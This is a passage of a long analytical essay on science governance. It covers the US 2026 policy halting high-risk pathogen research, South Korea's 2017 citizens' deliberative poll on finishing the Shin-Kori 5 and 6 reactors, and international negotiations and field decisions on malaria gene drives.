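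The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. On 5 May Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and, in the meantime, a halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until the new policy was in force, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

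The deadline passed in early September with no policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that this was "very disappointing". The government issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them, surprisingly, on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat.

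*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets a limit that the board did not set in 2016. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if it could also have serious consequences for society. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and be barred from new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, is generally still allowed. Privately funded research is also generally still allowed, because a full ban would need a new law.

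NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition. Scientists were unsure what it prohibited. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that its categories were broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks.

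The policy has settled little in practice so far. Agencies had 90 days to set up a new review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage of the policy gives them 180 days for their own guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay paused until both the review body and the guidance are in place. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no such guidance from NIH. By then the projects had been on hold for about 17 months, almost as long as the board took to report during the first pause.

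### Did the field need a verdict?

Defenders of the 2017 framework can argue that a review procedure was the right result. Experts disagreed about the risk by a factor of millions, so a fixed list of banned experiments would have reflected the views of whoever controlled the drafting. The list would also have gone out of date. The 2026 policy forbids mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which hardly anyone was worried about in 2014. A review lets officials consider what a particular team wants to learn and whether there is a safer way to learn it.

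The 2026 policy supports this argument, probably more than its drafters intended. Its ban depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote adds that the potential medical benefits should be weighed against them. The new review body has to make that judgement for every borderline project, and should normally take no more than 90 days. After almost twelve years, the government had decided on a ban but still needed a procedure to determine which experiments it covered.

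But the defence holds only if people can learn from the procedure. When a committee publishes its decisions, researchers can see roughly where the limits are and critics can point out inconsistencies, much as lawyers do with court judgments. The three reviews were confidential, so researchers and critics could not do this. NIH's recombinant DNA committee had also begun with guesses about risk, but its requirements were public and it relaxed them as evidence came in. Under the virus framework, nobody outside the department had enough information to say whether the framework was too strict or too lax.

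Part of the 2026 design addresses this. A single body will serve the whole government, so NIH staff will no longer be the only people who assess the risks of what NIH funds, although the agency will still make the final funding decision. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers have declared that the rules do not apply. Under the 2017 framework, the committee never saw such projects.

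## South Korea's citizen vote on two partly built reactors, 2017

In 2017 South Korea stopped building two nuclear reactors and asked a randomly drawn panel of citizens whether to finish them. The panel chose to finish them, and its answer came 88 days after the organising committee started work. By comparison, the first American pause on virus research lasted 38 months. President Moon Jae-in had told voters he would cancel the reactors, but he had also promised to follow the panel's decision, and he did.

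### A campaign pledge and a three-month pause

The reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were under construction in the southeastern city of Ulsan when Moon took office in May 2017. Se Young Jang wrote in The Diplomat that the site worried people because almost 4 million lived within 30 kilometres, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima, and because the strongest earthquake ever recorded in South Korea had struck less than 50 kilometres away in 2016. But the project had already cost about $1.4 billion and was officially 28.8 per cent complete, though construction work alone was only 10.4 per cent complete.

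On 19 June Moon said he would seek a social consensus on the reactors and abide by it. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (Joo, Lee and Park, 2019), an evaluation by researchers at Hanyang University, reports that the cabinet took up the matter eight days later, though it was not on the advance agenda, and decided to halt construction while a committee organised a public deliberation. The industry ministry then asked Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-run company building the reactors, to stop work, and the company's board agreed on 14 July. KHNP expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million) for looking after the site and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That was about 4 per cent of the 2.6 trillion won that the press expected the country to lose if Moon cancelled the project.

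Neither side had asked for a deliberation. Environmental groups, which had collected 338,000 signatures against the reactors and other nuclear projects, accused Moon of backing away from his pledge. Residents near the plant, who had invited it for the jobs and development, said the government was breaking its commitments to them. Opposition politicians called the pause illegal, and the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo* asked why the country had a parliament if a citizens' jury would decide energy policy.

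The committee had a thin legal basis, an internal executive directive that the prime minister issued on 17 July without a vote in parliament. The panel could only make a recommendation, so only Moon's public commitment bound the government to follow it. If the panel chose to resume construction, he could keep that commitment without a new law, because the government controlled KHNP and the regulator had licensed construction in 2016. Cancelling would probably have been harder, since it meant permanently ending a licensed project and settling compensation claims. It is unknown whether Moon would have kept his commitment in that case.

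### Polling people after they have studied the question

The committee based its design on deliberative polling, a method that the American political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give some of those people balanced information and time to question experts and talk to one another, and then survey them again. Participants answer individually, whereas members of most citizens' assemblies have to agree on a text. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had studied the question. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin argued that the choice about the reactors depended partly on values, and that technocrats should not simply apply their own.

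The government chose the nine committee members from 17 candidates with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, statistics, or conflict management, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. The committee ran the process but had no vote on the reactors. It called its version of a deliberative poll a "participatory survey" because it wanted to add communication with the wider public. Joo and colleagues also cite a manager at the polling company, who said the committee avoided the name "deliberative poll" because using it would have meant paying Fishkin and his institute and involving their staff.

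| Stage | Date in 2017 | People | Views on the reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, by telephone | 25 August–9 September | 20,006 | 36.6% resume, 27.6% stop, 35.8% undecided |
| Draw of the panel | 11–13 September | 500 | 184 resume, 138 stop, 178 undecided |
| Orientation and second survey | 16 September | 478 | – |
| Third survey, at the start of the final weekend | 13 October | 471 | about 130 undecided |
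| Fourth survey, at the end of the weekend | 15 October | 471 | 275 resume, 196 stop |

The first survey matched the adult population by region, sex and age. Of those who answered, 5,981 were interested in taking part, and 5,047 remained after some withdrew or could not be reached. The committee then drew 500 of them so that the panel matched the survey by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Volunteers probably cared more about the issue than the average Korean, but matching them by opinion prevented either side from being overrepresented.

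Participants received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the first two chapters, on the process and on nuclear power in general, and each camp wrote one chapter making its case. Half the copies had the camps' chapters in reverse order. A panel of specialists checked the numbers but not the rest of the arguments. There were also eleven video lectures, one about the process and five from each camp. Experts from both sides answered questions in the weeks before the final meeting.

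The panel then spent three days together in the city of Cheonan. The four sessions covered the general case for and against, safety and the environment, economics, and closing arguments. Each camp gave a presentation, and participants discussed it for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Every group then put one question to each camp, which had two minutes to answer. The other camp had two minutes to rebut, and the first had one more minute to reply.

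### How the undecided made up their minds

Over the weekend the number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to about 13, according to *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019). Everyone eventually chose a side, and *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports 275 votes to resume construction and 196 to stop. The committee announced a result of 59.5 per cent to 40.5 per cent, a slightly wider margin than the raw count, presumably because it weighted the answers to match the population. Support for resuming had grown in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties.

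The measured effect of the deliberation depends on which survey is used as the starting point. Shortly before the result, an ordinary poll reported by The Korea Post found 43.8 per cent for abandoning the reactors and 43.2 per cent for resuming. The panel had moved a long way from that result. But in the committee's own first survey, 57 per cent of those with an opinion already wanted to resume, only two and a half points below the final figure. The undecided ended up dividing in much the same way as everyone else.

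The same thing happened in 2019, when the city of Changwon used this method to decide whether to allow a large shopping mall. Of the residents who had an opinion, about 74 per cent supported the mall both before and after the deliberation. These totals can hide people who switched sides in opposite directions, so they do not show that nobody learned anything. But in both cases, a large telephone survey that left out the undecided would have predicted the result quite well.

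The participants learned a lot by the committee's measures. They took 92 per cent of the online lectures, and their score on a knowledge quiz rose with each survey, reaching 93.8 per cent. About two-thirds read the whole sourcebook. Joo and colleagues are unimpressed by the quiz, because citizens are consulted for their perspective, not to train them as nuclear engineers. A quiz also covers facts that everybody accepts, whereas the participants struggled mainly with facts that the experts disputed.

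On the second day the two camps argued over whether low doses of radiation had caused cancer near nuclear plants. On the third they disagreed about whether existing power stations could meet demand in 2030 and how far the price of solar panels would fall. The participants grew so frustrated in the last question session that the experts and the moderator had to ask them to be patient. The committee had specialists to check figures in the sourcebook but nobody in the room to say which camp's forecast was more credible, and two-minute rebuttals could not establish that. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy*, a 2020 analysis of the Korean case in *Applied Energy*, finds that learning during the process deepened political divides on the issue. This is plausible if people resolved such disputes by trusting the side they already preferred.

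### Finish these two, then build fewer

The last survey also asked about nuclear power in general: 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to reduce it, 35.5 per cent to keep it at its current level and 9.7 per cent to expand it. Based on both answers, Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, disputes Japanese newspaper reports that citizens had rejected Moon's phase-out. In Isozaki's account, the participants cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, but seem to have concluded that the country could not replace it quickly enough to abandon reactors it was already building.

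Moon acted on both answers. On 22 October, two days after the committee reported, he announced that construction would resume and asked supporters of his original pledge to accept this. He also said that the government would allow no other new reactors and aimed to shut down an old one, Wolsong 1, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Participants had also asked for follow-up measures, mainly stricter safety standards, more investment in renewable energy and a plan for spent fuel. Moon promised action on the first two.

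The panel's second answer, on the future of nuclear power, deserved less weight than Moon gave it. The government had asked the panel only about the two reactors, and the camps had spent the weekend arguing about them. The outlook for energy policy was only one of the five subjects in the camps' video lectures, and nobody had organised a full debate on how much nuclear power South Korea should have in 30 years, what would replace it or what that would cost.

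### Complaints from both camps

A team from Seoul National University monitored the process and found that the two sides' experts were unequal. The ten speakers for resuming construction were seven academics and three KHNP employees, almost all of them specialists in nuclear power. Only six of the twelve speakers for stopping construction were academics, and the others included campaigners, a financial analyst and a local resident. Yun Sun-jin, an academic whom Joo and colleagues cite, did not see a problem with non-specialists providing information. She thought the bigger weakness of the camp for stopping was poor preparation, because it was a loose coalition of about 900 groups that struggled to produce material and make decisions in time.

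On 20 September the committee tried to balance the two sides by asking the government to stop KHNP and state research institutes from helping the campaign to resume construction. The pro-construction delegation (건설재개 측 대표단, 2017) protested that the committee had done what the other side wanted, while the government went on promoting its phase-out. This complaint had some merit, because a government that has promised to be neutral should no more use its resources to win a public vote than a publicly owned company should.

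The two sides also fought over the sourcebook. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that the opponents of the reactors had accepted only two of its side's 19 objections to their chapter and added five others as notes, leaving twelve claims that it considered false. These negotiations delayed the book from 16 to 28 September and cut the reading time from about four weeks to two. A participant later told Joo and colleagues that the delay had not mattered, because the panel did not know about it, but that the videos had contained too little information.

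Participants complained more about the lack of time to talk. An hour was short for a group of nine or ten, and each group spent much of it agreeing on questions for the experts. A critic cited by Joo and colleagues calculated that each person had less than two minutes to speak in the group discussions, which would make the weekend more like a well-run hearing than a deliberation.

The Seoul team recommended at least a year of preparation for future cases. At the rate KHNP expected, a one-year pause in construction would have cost about 400 billion won, and the committee had cited the cost of the idle site as one reason the case was unusual. Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if preparation starts after construction stops. The government could have spent the spring agreeing on a sourcebook and rules for the campaigns, then halted construction for the final month. The committee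 conceded in its report that someone should first have studied the conflict and checked whether it suited public deliberation.

The anti-nuclear side lost but mostly accepted the vote. Some groups were unhappy, but many said they would respect the decision. *Singori Nuclear Reactors 5 and 6's Public Consultation and the Tasks Ahead* (2018), an assessment from the anti-nuclear side, calls the consultation meaningful because the public took part directly in energy policy for the first time. The winners were also gracious, though their delegation regretted the unverified data and the limits on its experts. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) found that participants who thought the process was fair were more likely to have changed their minds. Fair treatment may make people open to persuasion, or people who have been persuaded may think well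 of whoever persuaded them.

### How much say for the neighbours?

The panel matched the national population by region, so people near the plant had no more influence than people hundreds of kilometres away. Jang considered this one of the main faults of the process. Giving local people more influence would have been difficult because they disagreed with each other. People within about five kilometres tended to want the reactors, which brought money and work, while citizens' groups in Ulsan and nearby Busan wanted to cancel them because of the risk of earthquakes. The choice of boundary for the affected area would therefore have strongly influenced the result.

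When the final survey asked participants to say in their own words what the government should do next, they mentioned local people and businesses 189 times, more than anything except nuclear power and renewable energy. This surprised Kim and Yim, who work at a Korean science university, because the earlier materials had barely mentioned compensating residents. They attribute this to the closing speech against the reactors, which described villagers near another plant who had spent years demanding relocation, and conclude that the most recent thing participants heard had biased them.

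The order of speeches may well have mattered, and organisers should worry about it. But Kim and Yim's figures suggest a simpler explanation. Participants called for compensating residents 71 times when they considered stopping construction, and only 19 times when they considered resuming it. If construction had stopped, the area would have lost jobs and payments, and it makes sense to compensate people for that.

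A later deliberation raised the boundary problem of whom to include. In July 2020, 81.4 per cent of a panel of local residents supported more storage for spent fuel at the Wolsong plant in Gyeongju. Moon Chaeseok reports in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* that opponents called the process invalid because it had left out people in neighbouring Ulsan.

### Was the promise a way out?

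Some critics thought that Moon wanted to lose the vote, because cancelling the reactors would have been expensive and a vote by citizens let him drop his pledge to do so without taking the blame. One environmentalist argued that he could have made the decision himself and persuaded the country to accept it, for instance by closing older reactors sooner in return.

The result suited the president in some ways, but he could not have counted on it. Four Gallup surveys showed the two sides within a few points of each other, and a vote to stop would have left his government with the full cost of cancelling the reactors, so his promise to follow the panel's decision was a risk. The panel also went against his declared position, which is good evidence that the organisers did not steer the vote towards the government's preference. Germany's ethics commission, by contrast, had recommended what Merkel's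 government already intended to do.

With only two possible answers, everyone could see by late October that Moon had kept his promise.

### Questions with more than two answers

In 2018 South Korea tried the method on a harder subject, when a committee asked a panel of citizens how universities should select students. Interested parties and experts first wrote four complete proposals at a workshop, and the panel then studied them over two meetings. Three of the proposals graded the entrance exam by ranking students against one another, and one used fixed standards. Since each proposal had its own advocates, the panel heard three times as much in favour of ranking as in favour of fixed standards. The committee also dropped a discussion of the purpose of education after supporters of ranking complained that it would favour the other side.

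Joo and colleagues call this deliberation a failure because the government did not turn its result into policy. They quote another specialist who compared the schedule to giving someone one hour to solve five difficult equations that take five hours each. The organisers' choice of options also mattered more with four packages than it had in 2017, when there were only two options and both camps knew what they were.

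People can change their minds on complicated questions. In May 2023 the National Assembly held a televised deliberative poll on election rules. Support for filling more seats by proportional representation rose from 27 to 70 per cent, according to *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. That shift was far larger than any in the reactor vote, probably because few people had thought about the subject before. But the Assembly had not promised to follow the poll, and for the 2024 election it cut the number of proportional seats from 47 to 46.

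A citizens' proposal on pensions fared somewhat better. In April 2024, about 500 citizens convened by the Assembly preferred, by 56 to 43 per cent, a plan to raise contributions from 9 to 13 per cent of income and pensions from 40 to 50 per cent of average earnings. Legislators failed to agree before their term ended. In March 2025 the next Assembly passed a law that set contributions at 13 per cent, as in the citizens' plan, but raised pensions only to 43 per cent, so it is hard to say whether legislators followed the citizens.

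### The reactors in 2026

Shin-Kori 5 and 6 are now called Saeul 3 and 4. The project's schedule has grown from 127 to 148 months, mainly because KHNP strengthened the design against earthquakes and changed the wastewater system, according to Asia Economy's *Commission Requests Additional Data... To Be Resubmitted on December 30*. The three-month pause can account for only a small part of that delay.

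Saeul 3 achieved its first chain reaction on 12 April 2026. It shut down automatically in August after what the regulator considered an operator error. KHNP stopped it again in September because of a steam leak, putting the planned October start of commercial operation in doubt. The regulator expects to decide on an operating licence for Saeul 4 in December, according to the World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*.

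The panel's other answer stood only until Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after his election in 2022. Builders began work on two more large reactors in May 2025 and May 2026, and KHNP has chosen a site for another two, as Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea Picks Sites for New Nuclear Power Projects* reports. In October 2026 the regulator let Kori 3 and 4, whose 40-year design lives had expired, run for ten more years, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026). Moon's 2017 policy would have closed both permanently.

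## Gene drives and international negotiation, 2016–2026

A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, for instance of mosquitoes. It could cross an international border, so a release could affect people under different national governments. The people in Ulsan who complained that a vote on nuclear waste in the next city had left them out at least shared a national government with the voters. Since 2016 the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on protecting nature, have argued over whether anyone should release a gene drive and on what conditions.

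International negotiators never imposed a moratorium on gene drives, but they still had plenty of time to negotiate because the technology was not ready. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* still treated the use of gene drives in Africa as a question for the future, and nobody has reported releasing one into the wild.

### How a gene drive spreads

Animals carry two copies of most genes and pass on one at random, so each of their young has an even chance of inheriting a particular copy. A gene drive is inherited more often than that. Most designs carry instructions for a molecular cutting tool. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the tool cuts the partner chromosome at the spot where the drive is missing, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. More than 90 per cent of the young can then inherit the drive, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

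Suppose a new version of a gene makes up 10 per cent of the copies of that gene in a mosquito population that mates at random. About 1 per cent of the mosquitoes then have two copies of the new version, 18 per cent have one and 81 per cent have none. With ordinary inheritance, mosquitoes with one copy pass it to half their young, so the new version's share in the next generation stays at 1 + 9 = 10 per cent. If a gene drive raises the rate from half to 95 per cent, the share rises to 1 + 17.1 = 18.1 per cent and keeps rising in later generations.

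| Generation | Ordinary inheritance | Gene drive (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 51% |
| 4 | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 10% | 91% |
| 6 | 10% | 98% |

Real mosquito populations would not match the table exactly. The drive may weaken its carriers, and some chromosomes mutate at the cut site so that the drive can no longer cut them. But a mosquito generation takes only a few weeks, so a drive that worked well could spread throughout a local population within a year of a fairly small release.

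One kind of drive would stop mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite. Another would leave females infertile, or produce too few of them, so that the population collapses. Either kind would spread wherever the mosquitoes went, so a country that released one would in effect be deciding for its neighbours, who could not easily get rid of it. Refusing to release one also affects the neighbours, because malaria can spread back to them from a country that still has it.

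### A moratorium refused

In June 2016 the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. They recommended working in stages and deciding after each one whether to continue, but this advice was not binding on researchers.

Six months later, at a meeting in Cancún, Mexico, campaign groups asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium. The parties refused. Their decision, *Synthetic biology*, instead extended a precautionary approach to some gene-drive organisms. Under that approach, a government should not put off protection against a serious threat just because full scientific certainty is lacking.

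The parties also agreed on a working definition of synthetic biology, the field of redesigning living things. The Convention deals with gene drives as part of this field. The agreement came almost seven years after campaigners first brought synthetic biology to the Convention, according to ETC Group's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016). ETC Group, which is critical of the technology, saw the meeting as mostly progress.

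### The wording of 2018

The Convention's Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology met in Montreal for four days in December 2017. It concluded that a release might call for the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities whose knowledge, livelihoods or use of land and water it could affect. In principle, this means a community learns what researchers are planning and can refuse before they begin.

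Eleven months later the parties met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and adopted another decision titled *Synthetic biology*. It calls on governments to consider introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment, even for experiments, only when three conditions hold:

- Somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, "as appropriate".
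- "Where appropriate", somebody has "sought or obtained" the consent or involvement of the communities that the release might affect, in line with national circumstances and law.

The first condition is fairly firm, although the decision does not specify how much risk is too much. The third has so many qualifications that almost any government could meet it. A minister who asked a village for consent and was refused could still claim to have sought it, and a country whose law does not recognise such consent could argue that the condition did not apply.

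Opponents of gene drives celebrated, and the campaign group GMWatch ran the headline *United Nations hits the brakes on gene drives* (2018). Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reported that some people in the talks saw the decision as a way to establish a moratorium. Others were less satisfied. Campaigners had wanted "a clear moratorium", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN biodiversity convention agrees precautionary approach synthetic biology* (2018).

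Supporters of the research had good reason to be pleased with the same paragraph. The parties listed conditions for releases, explicitly including experimental ones, and so accepted that a release could be legitimate. A research project that was already assessing risks and asking villages for permission could present the decision as an endorsement of its methods.

Both sides could claim success because the parties had only described how a government should decide. The Asilomar statement at least specified what kind of laboratory a given experiment needed, but the 2018 decision does not specify whether a health minister should approve a particular mosquito.

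### Decisions that need everyone

The Convention's parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so they decide them by consensus. The president of a meeting proposes a text, and it passes if nobody formally objects. Any government that cares enough can therefore hold up a decision until the others change or remove the wording it opposes.

Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) describes how this method worked in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, during a dispute over the causes of biodiversity loss. After consulting ministers behind closed doors, the Armenian presidency proposed compromises that kept a sentence about tackling underlying causes but dropped a passage on transforming the world's economic and financial systems. The president adopted the result once nobody objected. Texts produced this way often require little of anyone because every government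 has to accept them.

The process is also slow, because the parties usually meet only every two years. Their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, ran so late that too few delegations remained to take decisions, and the talks resumed in Rome months later, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). If governments don't settle an issue at one summit, it may have to wait for the next, which after Yerevan will be in 2028.

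In 2018 the parties said that specific guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives "may be useful". They adopted voluntary guidance in November 2024 under the Cartagena Protocol, a separate agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research called the outcome a turning point and expected national authorities and researchers to find the guidance valuable. The network supports the research, but its judgement is believable here because a small country with few specialists gains a good deal from a shared list of what to check before it approves a gene-drive mosquito.

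The parties had much more trouble agreeing on how to monitor new technology. At their 2022 meeting in Montreal, a few governments tried to stop further discussion of synthetic biology by disputing whether it counted as a "new and emerging issue", according to Third World Network, a research and campaign group that favours strict rules. The parties had asked for an analysis of that question in 2014. They eventually gave a new expert group two years to identify and assess recent developments, a task known as horizon scanning. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research criticised how the group did this.

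In Cali the parties argued over whether to continue the scanning. Their decision, *Synthetic biology* (2024), provided for a plan to help poorer countries build expertise and for another expert group. Third World Network called the decision hollow. The two camps disagreed about what the summit had achieved, but they were mostly judging different documents.

The pattern has continued. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim 2025) reports that a small minority of governments blocked work on further risk guidance at a meeting in Panama in October 2025. In July and August 2026, more than 1,000 delegates and observers came to Nairobi for two rounds of preparatory talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

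The draft decision from the first round, *Synthetic biology* (2026), is full of square brackets, which negotiators put around wording that not everyone has accepted. One bracketed paragraph would set up a new expert group, and the alternative beneath it says a new group "is not necessary". The delegates could not agree whether to remind or urge governments to take a precautionary approach. The draft also asks for a review of everything the Convention has done on synthetic biology since 2010, to identify gaps and duplication. That review would be due shortly before the summit after next, probably around 2030.

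The parties adopted nearly 50 decisions in Yerevan, including one on synthetic biology and one on risk assessment, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

### A moratorium that lost by one vote

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) is a useful comparison because its members vote. They are governments, non-governmental groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. In 2004 they passed a resolution calling for a moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms. In 2016, in Hawai‘i, they asked the union to develop a policy on synthetic biology and told it not to endorse gene-drive research until it had assessed the implications. At the next congress, in Marseille, they started a process to write the policy.

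IUCN members voted on the resulting policy in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, nine years after the first request. The policy covers any use of synthetic biology that might affect nature, whether in conservation, farming, industry or medicine, according to IUCN (2025). It passed with a majority of 88 per cent, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). A separate motion proposed a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, a broader group than gene-drive organisms. It failed by a single vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025).

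Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic technology in conservation, called this a win for innovation, and GMWatch's report described it as a victory for biotechnology lobbyists. The result seems less clear than that. If 88 per cent supported the policy and almost half supported a moratorium, a large share of the members must have voted for both. They apparently wanted rules for assessing releases but no releases yet. Before the vote, some members had tried to make this position easier to support. The plenary text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, includes an alternative title with the phrase "precautionary deferment".

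A vote shows how divided the members are, which a consensus text tends to hide. It can also settle a matter by a very small margin, and governments that lost by one vote would have had little reason to obey a legally binding ban. Less was at stake here because the union's resolutions are not legally binding, though they guide its own work and put moral pressure on its members. The Convention's 2026 draft lists the new policy among documents that governments may take into account.

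### An assembly for the whole world

The people in these negotiations represented governments or organisations with a position to defend. In 2020 the political scientist John Dryzek, the law professor Dianne Nicol and others proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, the technology that makes modern gene drives possible. Under their proposal, members would meet for a week or more, hear from experts and advocates, and discuss the evidence in small groups and then all together. An advisory committee of specialists and interested parties would keep the information balanced.

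The assembly was to have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policy-makers or activists in the field, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Wellcome Genome Campus Society and Ethics Research lead on a UK citizens' assembly*. The organisers planned to send the recommendations to the UN secretary-general, the heads of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, and ministers around the world, according to Participedia. They also planned a documentary so that others could follow the discussion.

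The global assembly appears never to have met, but its supporters organised smaller juries in countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. The UK jury considered the editing of human embryos. *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science* (2024) finds that such exercises had very little influence on the technical side of the embryo debate. The scientific and public discussions took place at the same time but hardly mixed. Organisers of the UK jury presented this kind of work at an international summit in 2023, but even that did not change the technical discussion.

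Money and the pandemic may explain part of the failure, but the design was a more basic problem. The proposed question was whether there should be "global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies". An assembly could answer yes, as most people probably would, without requiring any particular official to act. None of the intended recipients could regulate genome editing worldwide, and none had promised to follow the advice. A global assembly would need several governments to make the kind of promise Moon made to South Korea's panel, perhaps about a proposed release in one region. Nobody has persuaded governments to do this.

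### Three approvals and a shutdown in Burkina Faso

National governments and villages have made the first consequential decisions about modified malaria mosquitoes. Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London with core funding from the Gates Foundation, worked in Burkina Faso for more than a decade. It worked towards a gene drive in small steps, first releasing simpler mosquitoes whose modification would die out, so that researchers, regulators and residents could gain experience with them. In 2019 it released sterile males.

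The next step was a "male bias" mosquito, whose offspring are mostly male. Only female mosquitoes bite, and a population with few females shrinks. These mosquitoes had no gene drive, so ordinary inheritance would dilute the change over time. Target Malaria reports that the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a controlled release in July 2025. A health research ethics committee also approved it, and the communities at the field sites agreed to the work. The team made one small release on 11 August.

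A week later the authorities sealed the facilities that held the modified mosquitoes. On 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all activities. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* quotes the research ministry's announcement that it would destroy the remaining samples, and names the village of Souroukoudingan as the release site. The ministry gave no reason, according to *Burkina Faso suspends Gates Foundation backed Target Malaria project*.

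Politics probably had a large influence on Burkina Faso's decision to stop the Gates-backed malaria project. Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*, describes a campaign by anti-Western activists who called the project a threat to the country's control over its own health. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the order as one of several moves by the military government against non-governmental organisations. The project's mosquitoes contained no gene drive, so the decision is weak evidence of how the government would have judged the risks of one.

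Opponents also disputed that the villagers had really consented. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) alleged in a press release that the project had used intimidation and false promises and had divided communities, and that regulators lacked the staff and experience to oversee it. These allegations are serious, but the Centre is a committed opponent, and the project, which describes the communities as willing, is an equally interested party. Both would have benefited greatly from an independent record of how each village made its choice, but the parties to the Convention did not request one in their decision.

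Even perfect consent in Souroukoudingan would have covered only the people living there. The village is a sensible place to ask about mosquitoes whose modification fades away near the release site, but a successful gene drive would reach people hundreds of kilometres away whom nobody had consulted. Asking every village in its path would take years and let the last one overrule the rest, while asking only the first would let a few hundred people decide for millions. The parties to the Convention have known about this problem since at least 2018 but left it to "national circumstances", even though it arises largely because gene drives can cross national borders.

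Burkina Faso's government could close the project within days because it had legal power over everyone involved. No international body could do the same. The 2018 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity only "calls upon" governments. The Cartagena Protocol obliges its members to assess risks and to notify neighbours if they learn that a release may spread across the border and do significant harm, but it gives those neighbours no veto. The United States has joined neither treaty.

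### What waiting costs

Malaria killed 569,000 people in Africa in 2023, according to the World Health Organization. If a gene drive could prevent one in ten of these deaths, each year of delay after it was ready would lead to almost 57,000 preventable deaths. In *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, Pueyo (2026) argues that people can already eradicate malaria and the mosquitoes that spread it, but are choosing not to. On this view, a diplomat who asks for another two years of study should have to justify the deaths in the meantime.

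The argument is strong in principle, and supporters of precaution often pass over it too quickly. But it assumes that gene drives will work in the wild, where nobody has tested one. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* accepts that gene drives could transform malaria control and argues that countries still need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Some of that evidence has to come from field trials, so a government that stops them makes it harder to find out whether its caution was justified.

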